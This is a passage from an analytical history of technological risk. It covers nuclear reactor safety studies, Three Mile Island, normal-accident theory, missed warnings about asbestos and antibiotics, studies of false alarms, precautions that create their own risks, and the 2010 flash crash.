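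Their worst example concerned the control rods that stop the chain reaction. WASH-1400 needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when a single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, the answer was one in a trillion. If all the rods failed in 1% of the cases where one did, it was one in a million. The team had no good way to choose, so they multiplied the two answers and took the square root:

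√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate that drew on an actual failure, at a German reactor where a test had found the shutdown system not working. That made the chance of a failed shutdown four or five times what WASH-1400 had said.

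Other problems were harder to quantify. The team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added as little risk as the study claimed. But the study also gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Nobody could prove that the trees were complete, and some reviewers had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up."

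The power industry's research institute disagreed about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that WASH-1400 was most likely quite pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, the error was less than a factor of four. The institute's interest in that conclusion does not make it wrong.

The NRC accepted the review in January 1979 and told its staff to be cautious with the method. According to an NRC history, one official later recalled that this "had a chilling effect on the staff". This was unfortunate because Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the agency was ignoring the most useful part of WASH-1400. The study had found that small leaks, routine shutdowns that went wrong and human error contributed a lot to the risk, yet neither the agency's research nor its rules gave them much priority.

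### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system because less heat was leaving it, and a relief valve opened to let steam out.

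Backup pumps should have sent water to the steam generators, but someone had left valves closed on both backup lines, as NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) reported a week later. The relief valve then stuck open when the pressure fell. A light in the control room went out because the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and they went on believing so for more than two hours while cooling water escaped through it.

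The emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators had no instrument that showed the water level around the fuel. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank higher up in the system. The leak was at the top of that tank, so water surged up into it while the core was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the system would then have no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. They therefore cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that the core would have survived if they had left the emergency cooling alone, even with the valve stuck open.

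As the pressure dropped, the main coolant pumps began to shake, and the operators turned them off. The water boiled away until the top of the fuel was uncovered, and the fuel overheated and partly melted.

Very little radioactivity escaped. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and later studies found negligible effects on health. That fits WASH-1400's estimate that the most likely core melt would kill nobody.

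The accident cast more doubt on the study's estimate of how often a core would melt. Large commercial reactors in the United States had run for some 300 reactor-years by the time of the Lewis review. At the estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by then was 1.5%. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, it was about 7%. These chances are low enough to make the estimate doubtful, but a single accident is not enough to show how wrong it was. The study had done better at ranking hazards, since the accident involved a routine fault, a small leak and a human error, all of which it had stressed.

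A leak like this had also happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, says that an NRC inspector raised concerns about it and that his superiors dismissed them. Jack Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, suggested in a memo that November that the company warn its customers. He worked outside the department responsible for operating procedures, which dismissed his suggestion. Both sources have strong views about the industry, but if Devanney's account is right, Babcock & Wilcox had been told of the hazard and discounted it.

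The NRC revived risk assessment after the accident. In 1989 it published a draft report that extended WASH-1400's analysis to five plants.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because of how their parts fit together. He thought better calculations would not solve the problem.

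He looked at two properties of a system. In one with complex interactions, failures combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't see, as when a leak makes a water gauge go up. In a linear system the parts affect each other in an expected order, as on an assembly line, where everyone can see which machine has stopped. The other property is tight coupling, which means that a failure spreads to the next part before anyone can intervene. A university is loosely coupled, because a professor can miss a lecture without the library collapsing. The two properties give a grid, on which Perrow placed many kinds of system:

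| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams, railways, power grids | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, post offices | universities, mines, research firms |

Systems in the top right of the grid have what he called normal accidents. They are normal because the system makes them inevitable, not because they happen often. Perrow thought that such systems also make contradictory demands on managers. Complexity calls for people on the spot who can think for themselves, but tight coupling calls for strict obedience to a plan, since there is no time for a discussion. (Trading programs that reacted to one another within seconds in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 had both properties.)

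This argument weakens the case for the usual remedy, adding another safety device, because a new device is also a new part that can fail or confuse people. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, builders added zirconium plates beneath the core as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

A little arithmetic shows when extra protection stops helping. Suppose that a plant needs emergency cooling once a year. Each backup pump has a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed, and a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident itself, perhaps by catching fire. With n pumps, the yearly chance of an accident is roughly

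(1/100)ⁿ + n/10,000

With one pump, the risk is about 101 in 10,000. A second pump reduces it to 3 in 10,000, a third raises it very slightly, and a fourth raises it to 4 in 10,000. Backups can therefore reduce risk, but Perrow's point shows that the harm they can do must also be counted. A fault tree that includes them only as protection omits that harm.

Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power. His theory gives little support for this, because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. An accident every ten years and one every ten million years are both inevitable if you wait long enough. He also placed systems on the grid by judgement, with no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to decide after a disaster that the system must have been complex.

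Charles Perrow called Three Mile Island "unexpected, incomprehensible, uncontrollable and unavoidable". The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed this in 2001, arguing that management failures explained it better. The Davis-Besse incident supports Hopkins's view, since the company might well have prevented the accident by passing on the warning. Perrow could reply that a complex plant produces many warnings and that this one stands out only because we know which valve stuck.

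### Aircraft carriers and nuclear alarms

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that did not have the constant disasters one would expect. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the work in a 1991 article, "Working in Practice but Not in Theory". The organisations included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck with a crew whose average age is about twenty.

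La Porte and Consolini answered Perrow's contradiction by arguing that these organisations switch between ways of working. On a quiet day, a carrier runs as an ordinary hierarchy with written procedures for every task. When flying gets busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In an emergency, the crew follows a well-practised plan. The organisations also reward people for reporting mistakes. In a story often repeated by admirers of the approach, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor in front of the crew.

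This shows that at least some organisations can meet both of Perrow's demands. But the researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether careless ones did the same things. An aircraft carrier also has plenty of money, constant practice and a crew who live at work, which most chemical plants do not.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other. He studied the command of American nuclear weapons because its record seemed to support the Berkeley researchers. It had strict discipline and a great deal of money, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. If Perrow was right, the archives should contain evidence of dangerous near misses despite that record.

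During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile heading for Florida because someone was running a test tape of an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon.

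Sagan also found a safety measure that could have caused a war. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In January 1968, a B-52 on this duty, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, commanders would have seen almost the same evidence as from a Soviet attack, which the patrol was meant to confirm or rule out.

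Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte objected that the two theories were not really rivals. Near misses are ambiguous evidence, since one can count Volk Field as a failure of the alarm or as a success for the officer in the car. Sagan's better evidence is that officers often had reasons to play down what had happened, so the lessons did not always reach the people who needed them.

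The lack of an accidental war is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of one had been 6% every year from 1945 to 1993, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 48 years without one. The record is enough to rule out a very high risk, but not to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from a risk of one in a million.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Perrow and Sagan wrote about technologies that already existed. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, asked when people could have changed a technology's course. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

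One of his cases was leaded petrol. Once car makers had designed engines for high-octane fuel and refiners had built plants to supply it, removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the plants.

Collingridge thought people should make decisions they can correct, because he considered the usual response, trying to predict better, mostly hopeless. He recommended choosing technologies whose faults show up quickly and are cheap to fix, and keeping alternatives available. He preferred many small units that each take a year to build to a few large ones that each take ten, because people can learn from the first small unit before ordering the rest.

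Keeping the option to change course costs money, and deciding whether to spend it still requires a forecast. Suppose a flexible design gives up $10 million a year for thirty years, or $300 million in total. If the technology turns out to be harmful, it does $200 million of damage a year, for three years with the flexible design and for thirty with the rigid one. Flexibility then avoids 27 years of damage, or $5.4 billion, so it is worth paying for if the chance of harm is above 300/5,400, or about 5.6%. Judging whether the chance is that high is much easier than predicting what the harm will be, but people who are sure their product is safe will still get it wrong.

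Collingridge's remedy of keeping decisions reversible also works badly for harms that accumulate. A government can close a CFC factory in a day, but the gas already in the air will keep destroying ozone for decades.

Some critics think the dilemma is overstated. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt (2010) questioned all its assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The history of technology gives them some support. In 1925, when hardly any engines depended on lead, Alice Hamilton and her colleagues knew enough about it to justify a delay, but the will to act was missing. Industry was thoroughly dependent on CFCs in 1987, yet richer countries had largely stopped making them by 1996. The dilemma describes CFCs well up to 1974, since nobody could have known about the harm, but it exaggerates how hard they were to remove. It is best treated as a common tendency whose strength depends on how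 early the first good warning comes and how cheap the substitutes are.

### An office for foresight

The US Congress had already tried the approach that Collingridge distrusted when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to tell its members about the likely effects of new technologies, including indirect ones. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 reports before Congress closed it in 1995.

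Nobody seems to have compared those reports systematically with what happened later. Such a comparison would be difficult because the reports mostly set out policy options and their possible consequences, and Congress usually chose one option or none. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from individual reports, and people who want the office back tend to cite the accurate ones.

In 1983 OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. Twenty years later a National Research Council committee reached much the same conclusion. This confirmed OTA's judgement of existing research, but that judgement was not a forecast. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote in a paper for OTA that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA refused. No country has built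 such a defence since, though the United States scaled back its plans, so those plans were never fully tested.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) is more relevant to secondary hazards. It had no estimate for smoke from burning cities, a hazard Crutzen and Birks first raised three years later, but it correctly warned that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those it tried to calculate.

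OTA's usefulness also depended on Congress, because most of its studies began with a committee's request. A hazard that no committee was responsible for might never reach it. Critics said that its reports took too long and repeated work done elsewhere, and some Republicans still resented its work on missile defence. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they cut off its budget of about $22 million a year. They did not repeal the law that created OTA, so it still legally exists, but without staff or funding.

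## Missed warnings and false alarms counted, 1995 to 2021

Few people have systematically checked warnings about technology, from the OTA or anyone else, against what happened afterwards. The European Environment Agency collected histories of hazards that governments acted on too late. Steffen Foss Hansen and his colleagues examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had acted needlessly. Both projects are useful, but neither measures how often people underestimate secondary hazards, mainly because of how they collected their cases.

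### Why famous cases are a poor sample

Books about disasters can lead readers to overestimate how often warnings are right, because they cover technologies that did harm, and somebody had warned about nearly every one. Suppose that scientists raise the alarm about 100 new products, that 20 of these turn out to be dangerous, and that governments ignore every alarm. A historian could truthfully write about 20 disasters, each with an ignored warning. Hardly anyone would write about the 80 products that did no harm, so readers would rarely learn that 80 of the 100 warnings were wrong.

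To judge how well governments respond to warnings, we would need to count all four outcomes:

| | Product was harmful | Product was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Government acted** | harm averted | false alarm |
| **Government did not act** | missed warning | warning rightly ignored |

Missed warnings are much the easiest to find. An averted harm leaves few traces, and people may mistake it for a false alarm.

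All fourteen case histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) are of missed warnings about "well-known hazards", including asbestos, radiation and CFCs. The agency asked specialists to find the date of the first warning about each hazard, describe how people responded, and set out the costs and benefits. Studying only missed warnings is a reasonable way to learn about delay, but it cannot show how common delay is.

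The editors looked for false alarms by inviting industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they thought suitable, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen and Tickner wrote this chapter for a second volume, which had 20 case studies and came out in January 2013 (IISD, 2013).

The fourteen histories also mix direct and secondary hazards. Asbestos is largely a direct hazard, because it mostly harms people who breathe in its dust, though the harm takes a long time to appear. Antibiotics in animal feed are a clearer example of a secondary hazard, because they harm people by changing bacteria.

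### A hundred years of asbestos

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who had spent ten years in the carding room of an asbestos factory. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who worked there when he started. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care over dust. The inquiry did not check what had happened to the other nine, and it left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

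The British government did not properly survey asbestos workers until the end of the 1920s. Its inspectors examined 363 of them and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter. The rate was 66% among people who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more and zero among those with less than four years. The American study of leaded petrol in 1926 looked at men with two years' exposure, and a similar study of asbestos workers would have found no asbestosis. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 and adopted a complete ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report.

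The historian Peter Bartrip thinks this dates the start of the delay too early. In *Too little too late* he accepts that isolated references to the danger appeared from the late 1890s, but finds no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for regulation until the late 1920s. He argues that the government looks well informed before then only if one pieces together scattered remarks in hindsight. If he is right, Britain took about three years to regulate asbestos, rather than 33. This is a fair warning that a historian can easily make a delay look longer by finding an earlier document. But the evidence was weak partly because nobody had looked for it, and the 1906 inquiry could have started with the nine dead workers.

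Bartrip's objection does not explain the later delay. In 1955 Richard Doll reported that lung cancer was ten times as common as expected among long-serving workers at one British factory. By 1964 most experts also accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, but Britain did not ban asbestos until 34 years later. A study for Greenpeace in the Netherlands estimated that banning asbestos there in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

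Gee and Greenberg blame much of the delay on what they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear. By the time doctors had measured the damage from old dust levels, factories had reduced the dust, and their owners could say that the figures no longer applied. Nobody could prove them wrong for another twenty years or more. Workers also cited the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party as evidence that the job was safe, but this overlooked those who had died of asbestosis. Judging warnings by a book of disasters also relies on a selective sample, but the workers' sample left out the bad cases instead of the harmless ones.

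### Thirty years of antibiotics in feed

In the early 1950s farmers began adding small doses of antibiotics to feed because it made animals grow faster. The drugs kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and these can reach people through food. *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) describes how British experts identified bacterial strains with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and used the results to warn about resistance. In 1969 a government committee under Michael Swann recommended that farmers promote growth only with antibiotics that had little use in medicine. A European ban on four growth promoters took effect thirty years later, on 1 July 1999, according to Hansard, the record of the British parliament. The last growth promoters remained legal until 2006.

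Britain soon responded to the Swann report by stopping farmers from buying penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters without a prescription. But farmers could still use other drugs, including avoparcin, which is chemically similar to vancomycin, an antibiotic that hospitals keep for infections that resist other treatment. Barton's *Antibiotic use in animal feed and its impact on human health* finds that there was little further response until researchers discovered vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of gut bacteria.

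Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995. Among samples of one species of enterococcus from Danish chickens, the share resistant to vancomycin then fell from about 73% to about 6% in five years. This is good evidence that avoparcin in feed had been promoting resistance, but it does not show how many people became ill as a result. Barton considers the misuse of antibiotics in human medicine the main cause of resistance. The Swann committee was therefore right about the mechanism, but nobody can say very precisely how much harm governments underestimated.

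### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for overreactions instead. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged cases of regulators acting against a risk that was not real or not serious. Most came from a few works by critics of regulation.

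They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. The authorities must have taken some regulatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and on journal articles if there was nothing else. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, which divides up as follows:

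| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

One of the four was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that carried an American warning label from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently by a mechanism that does not matter in humans. Another was food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to allow. The other two were the 1976 campaign to vaccinate Americans against swine flu and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a fungus again destroyed much of the crop. Neither was a precaution against a new technology.

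Hansen and colleagues went too far in concluding that concern about false alarms was not a reasonable argument against precaution. Four of their 88 cases were false alarms, which is less than 5%, but the 88 include many that they left undecided or excluded for other reasons. They classified 28 risks as real and four as false, so one in eight of the settled cases was a false alarm. If half of the 32 undecided risks turned out to be harmless, false alarms would make up 20 of 64 cases, or nearly a third.

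Many of the undecided cases may stay undecided, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had classified many highly uncertain risks as real. Among other things, he accused them of treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of causation. He wrote that these criteria could place even a nonexistent risk in the "real" category.

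Acid rain shows another problem with a yes-or-no classification. Hansen and Tickner call it a real risk because a federal review found damage to some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, though the review also found that most forests were not known to be affected. The critics had claimed that acid rain posed "little or no threat", so part of the disagreement was about how much damage it did, and classifying the risk as real doesn't resolve that part.

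Some exclusions are also debatable. A false claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but Hansen and colleagues did not count this as a false alarm because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. That follows from their definition, but it means they counted mistaken regulation rather than mistaken precautions in general. Hansen and Tickner defend the halt to American nuclear construction partly by citing the high cost of nuclear electricity, which is not a hazard. They also write that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study ignored human error, but human error was one of the risks it stressed.

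Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. A less sympathetic researcher would probably find more than four false alarms, but could hardly count all 88 cases, since they include second-hand smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer. The study is therefore good evidence that critics of regulation were often wrong to cry "false alarm". It provides little evidence of how often regulators act on false alarms, because its cases are not a random sample of the precautions governments have taken.

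### The cost of being careful

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose 1995 book *But Is It True?* supplied some of the 88 cases, thought most of the harm from precaution was invisible. If regulators keep a useful drug off the market for five years, some patients will die for lack of it, but nobody will know which ones. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people become safer mainly by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it.

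Wildavsky also argued that spending money on tiny risks can cause deaths, because richer people tend to live longer. Suppose every $100 million of spending leads to one extra death by making people poorer. A rule that costs $500 million would then cause five deaths, so it would do more harm than good if it prevented only three. The actual amount of spending that causes one extra death is hard to measure, partly because good health also makes people richer. In a related argument, the economist Viscusi (2024) says that legal mandates often lead American regulators to spend far too much per life saved, and that deliberately pessimistic estimates of risk can make policy worse.

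Wildavsky's argument is stronger for a kitchen appliance than for slow, cumulative hazards such as lead and CFCs, where it is weakest. Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions has the same weakness.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe, cannot guide a decision because every option carries risks. Growing a genetically modified crop might damage the environment, but refusing to grow it might leave people hungry, so the principle forbids both. He thought the principle seemed to give clear advice only because people noticed some risks and overlooked others. Sunstein accepted the more modest principle that governments may act before they have proof, which his argument does not refute, and he supported special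 precautions against catastrophes.

### Radio addicts

Some warnings about new technology closely resemble earlier ones. "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics", a 2020 article by the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben, opens with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who in 1941 described more than half of the children she studied as severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. People have since said much the same about television, video games and social media.

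Orben describes a cycle that begins when a new technology becomes popular with young people and adults worry that it is changing them. Politicians want to respond but do not know how, so they ask scientists for evidence. Little theory carries over from the previous technology, so the scientists start again with basic questions, such as whether time spent using the new one is associated with unhappiness. Before they have good answers, another technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

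Orben argues that the research is too slow and repetitive to show which worries are justified, though her article is sometimes used to dismiss worries about social media. Nobody properly measured what radio did to children in 1941, so Preston may have been wrong, or partly right about an effect too small to notice in a whole generation. Preston's language sounds silly now, which is one reason people remember it. A list of silly panics is as selective as a list of disasters, and no better a guide to whether the next warning is right.

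### Precautions with their own hazards

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), examined how efforts to reduce one risk can increase another. They called the risk that a policy is meant to reduce the target risk, and the one it creates or increases the countervailing risk. They distinguished four kinds of trade-off:

| | Same people bear the new risk | Different people bear it |
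|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | risk offset | risk transfer |
| **Different kind of harm** | risk substitution | risk transformation |

These new risks are secondary hazards of the precaution, and Graham and Wiener thought officials neglected them for familiar reasons. An agency in charge of one risk may have no duty to consider another, and the people who will bear the new risk may have no say in the decision. According to a National Academies report on risk assessment, very cautious policies also rest on the assumption that one can remove a hazard without creating significant new ones.

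The European antibiotic ban may have involved such a trade-off. A paper reprinted by The Poultry Site, a trade website, argues that the ban made farm animals sicker, so vets had to prescribe more antibiotics. Some of its authors worked for private consultancies, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it.

Sometimes a little more work removes most of the trade-off. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, but they can also form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. A ban considered by American officials in the late 1970s would have meant fewer cancers but perhaps more botulism among the same people. The officials instead required bacon makers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the formation of nitrosamines. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines within a year after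 monitoring began, and cured meat kept its protection against botulism.

### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, suspected that some of them had driven instead and died on the road. In a 2004 paper he estimated about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001. In 2006 he extended the period to twelve months and put the total at around 1,500, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

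He compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in the previous five years. Fatal crashes were above that average in all twelve months, and traffic on interstate highways had also increased. This is suggestive, but the method attributes the whole difference to fear of flying. Officially recorded road deaths averaged about 41,800 a year from 1996 to 2000 and rose to about 43,000 in 2002, but they were still around 42,900 in 2003 and 42,800 in 2004, so part of the increase may have had other causes.

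A rough calculation also suggests that 1,500 is high. Before the attacks Americans flew about 500 billion passenger miles a year on domestic flights. Suppose that a tenth of those miles moved to the roads, with only one person in each car. American roads had about 1.5 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so the extra deaths would be

50,000,000,000 × 1.5/100,000,000 = 750

Sharing cars would reduce this number, while a larger shift away from flying would raise it. Other researchers found that the increase in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, where police also recorded more impaired driving, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gigerenzer's conclusion that switching from flying to driving increased road deaths is plausible, and several hundred deaths would still be serious. But his figure is probably closer to an upper limit than a best estimate.

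### Cold homes in Japan

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its other reactors. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. In a study first released in 2019 and published in 2021, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated how many people died because they could not afford to heat their homes properly.

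Electricity prices rose by up to 38%, with larger increases in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. Neidell and his colleagues used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how much more dangerous cold weather became. They calculated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so if the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600.

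The design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because something that affected all of Japan equally would not explain a difference between regions. But the government also asked people to save electricity, and if it pressed harder where prices rose most, the estimated effect of prices may include some of the effect of that campaign. The study also leaves out deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel, and including them would make the shutdown look worse.

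Neidell and his colleagues compared their figure with 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation around Fukushima, and concluded that the shutdown had probably caused more deaths than the accident. The evacuation was also a precaution, so both figures mostly count deaths from avoiding radiation rather than from radiation. But the shutdown should be judged by how many deaths it prevented by making another accident less likely, since it could not save anyone from the one that had already happened. If another accident would also have led to 1,232 deaths, the shutdown would have had to prevent nearly four of them in four years to save as many people as it killed. That is very unlikely, although an accident closer to Tokyo could have been much worse. Japan could also have kept the reactors closed and avoided some of the deaths by helping poorer people with their heating bills.

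### Acting years in advance

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for people who had acted against a new kind of risk many years before it could do harm, with little chance to learn from experience. Good examples were hard to find. One candidate was the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had his patent on it kept secret. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, but a French team published anyway. Another was the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. It is a weaker example of foresight because the experiments that worried them had already begun.

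This may mean that people rarely act so early, or that when they do and it works, there is no disaster to write about. A search that relies on well-known cases cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How many false alarms there should be

Even an accurate count of false alarms and missed warnings would not show whether governments were too careful or too careless, because the two mistakes can have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a product is harmful. Let C be the cost of a precaution that proves unnecessary, including any new risks it creates, and let H be the net loss from failing to take one that was needed. Precaution is worthwhile when

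pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C/(C + H)

If a missed hazard does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, governments should act whenever the chance that a hazard is real is above 5%. If most suspected hazards were only just above that level, about nineteen out of twenty precautions would prove unnecessary, and the policy would still be right. A very low rate of false alarms could therefore mean that governments are waiting too long.

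In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu similar to the one that had caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. The government vaccinated about 40 million people, but no pandemic followed. One in every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. This was at least five times the rate among unvaccinated people.

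From the figures that Hansen and Tickner give, the campaign and the lawsuits that followed cost about $224 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, and we ignore inflation and put no separate value on lives, the campaign was worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic was above

224/1,950 ≈ 11%

Nobody could have known whether the chance was that high, but it was not a foolish bet. Officials deserve more criticism for hardly discussing a member's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the flu reappeared. They feared that distribution would take too long, a serious objection, but storing the vaccine might have avoided most of the injuries.

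The histories of asbestos and antibiotics show that governments sometimes waited decades to act after a credible warning, but not that people underestimate hazards more often than they overestimate them, or that they judge secondary hazards less accurately than direct ones. To find out, researchers would need to collect warnings written before anyone knew the outcome, including forgotten ones, and check what happened. They could start with the OTA's reports.

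## Machines that do harm without consciousness, 2010 to 2026

People accept that lead and chlorine do harm without wanting anything, but when a computer program that picks its own actions does harm, they tend to ask whether it is conscious. Simple programs that hardly anyone considers conscious had already caused serious trouble in the stock market by 2014, when the American philosopher John Searle argued that there is no danger of superintelligent computers rising up against us by themselves, because a machine without consciousness has no real motives.

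### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index of large companies was down by as much as 1,010 points for the day, or about 9%, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). It closed 348 points down.

Staff at the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published the official explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010; edited summary in MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). According to the report, a mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, so it decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company had once before sold that many over more than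 five hours, using human traders and programs that considered price and time. This time a single program sold all 75,000 in about twenty minutes.

The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds. When these firms traded the program's contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

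A simple model shows how this feedback might work. Let Vₜ be the number of contracts traded in minute t, and let B be the number that people would trade without the program. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale. Then

Vₜ = B + 0.09k Vₜ₋₁

and, as long as 0.09k is less than 1, volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09k). If each contract changes hands once, volume ends up 10% higher than it would have been without the program. If each changes hands five times, it is 82% higher, and at ten times it is ten times as high. At twelve, volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute. Nobody knows the right value of k for that afternoon, and it would have varied. But a program that took account of price would have had a reason to slow down as the market fell.

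High-frequency traders at first bought about 3,300 more E-mini contracts than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, and soon they were mostly trading with each other. In one fourteen-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. By then, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

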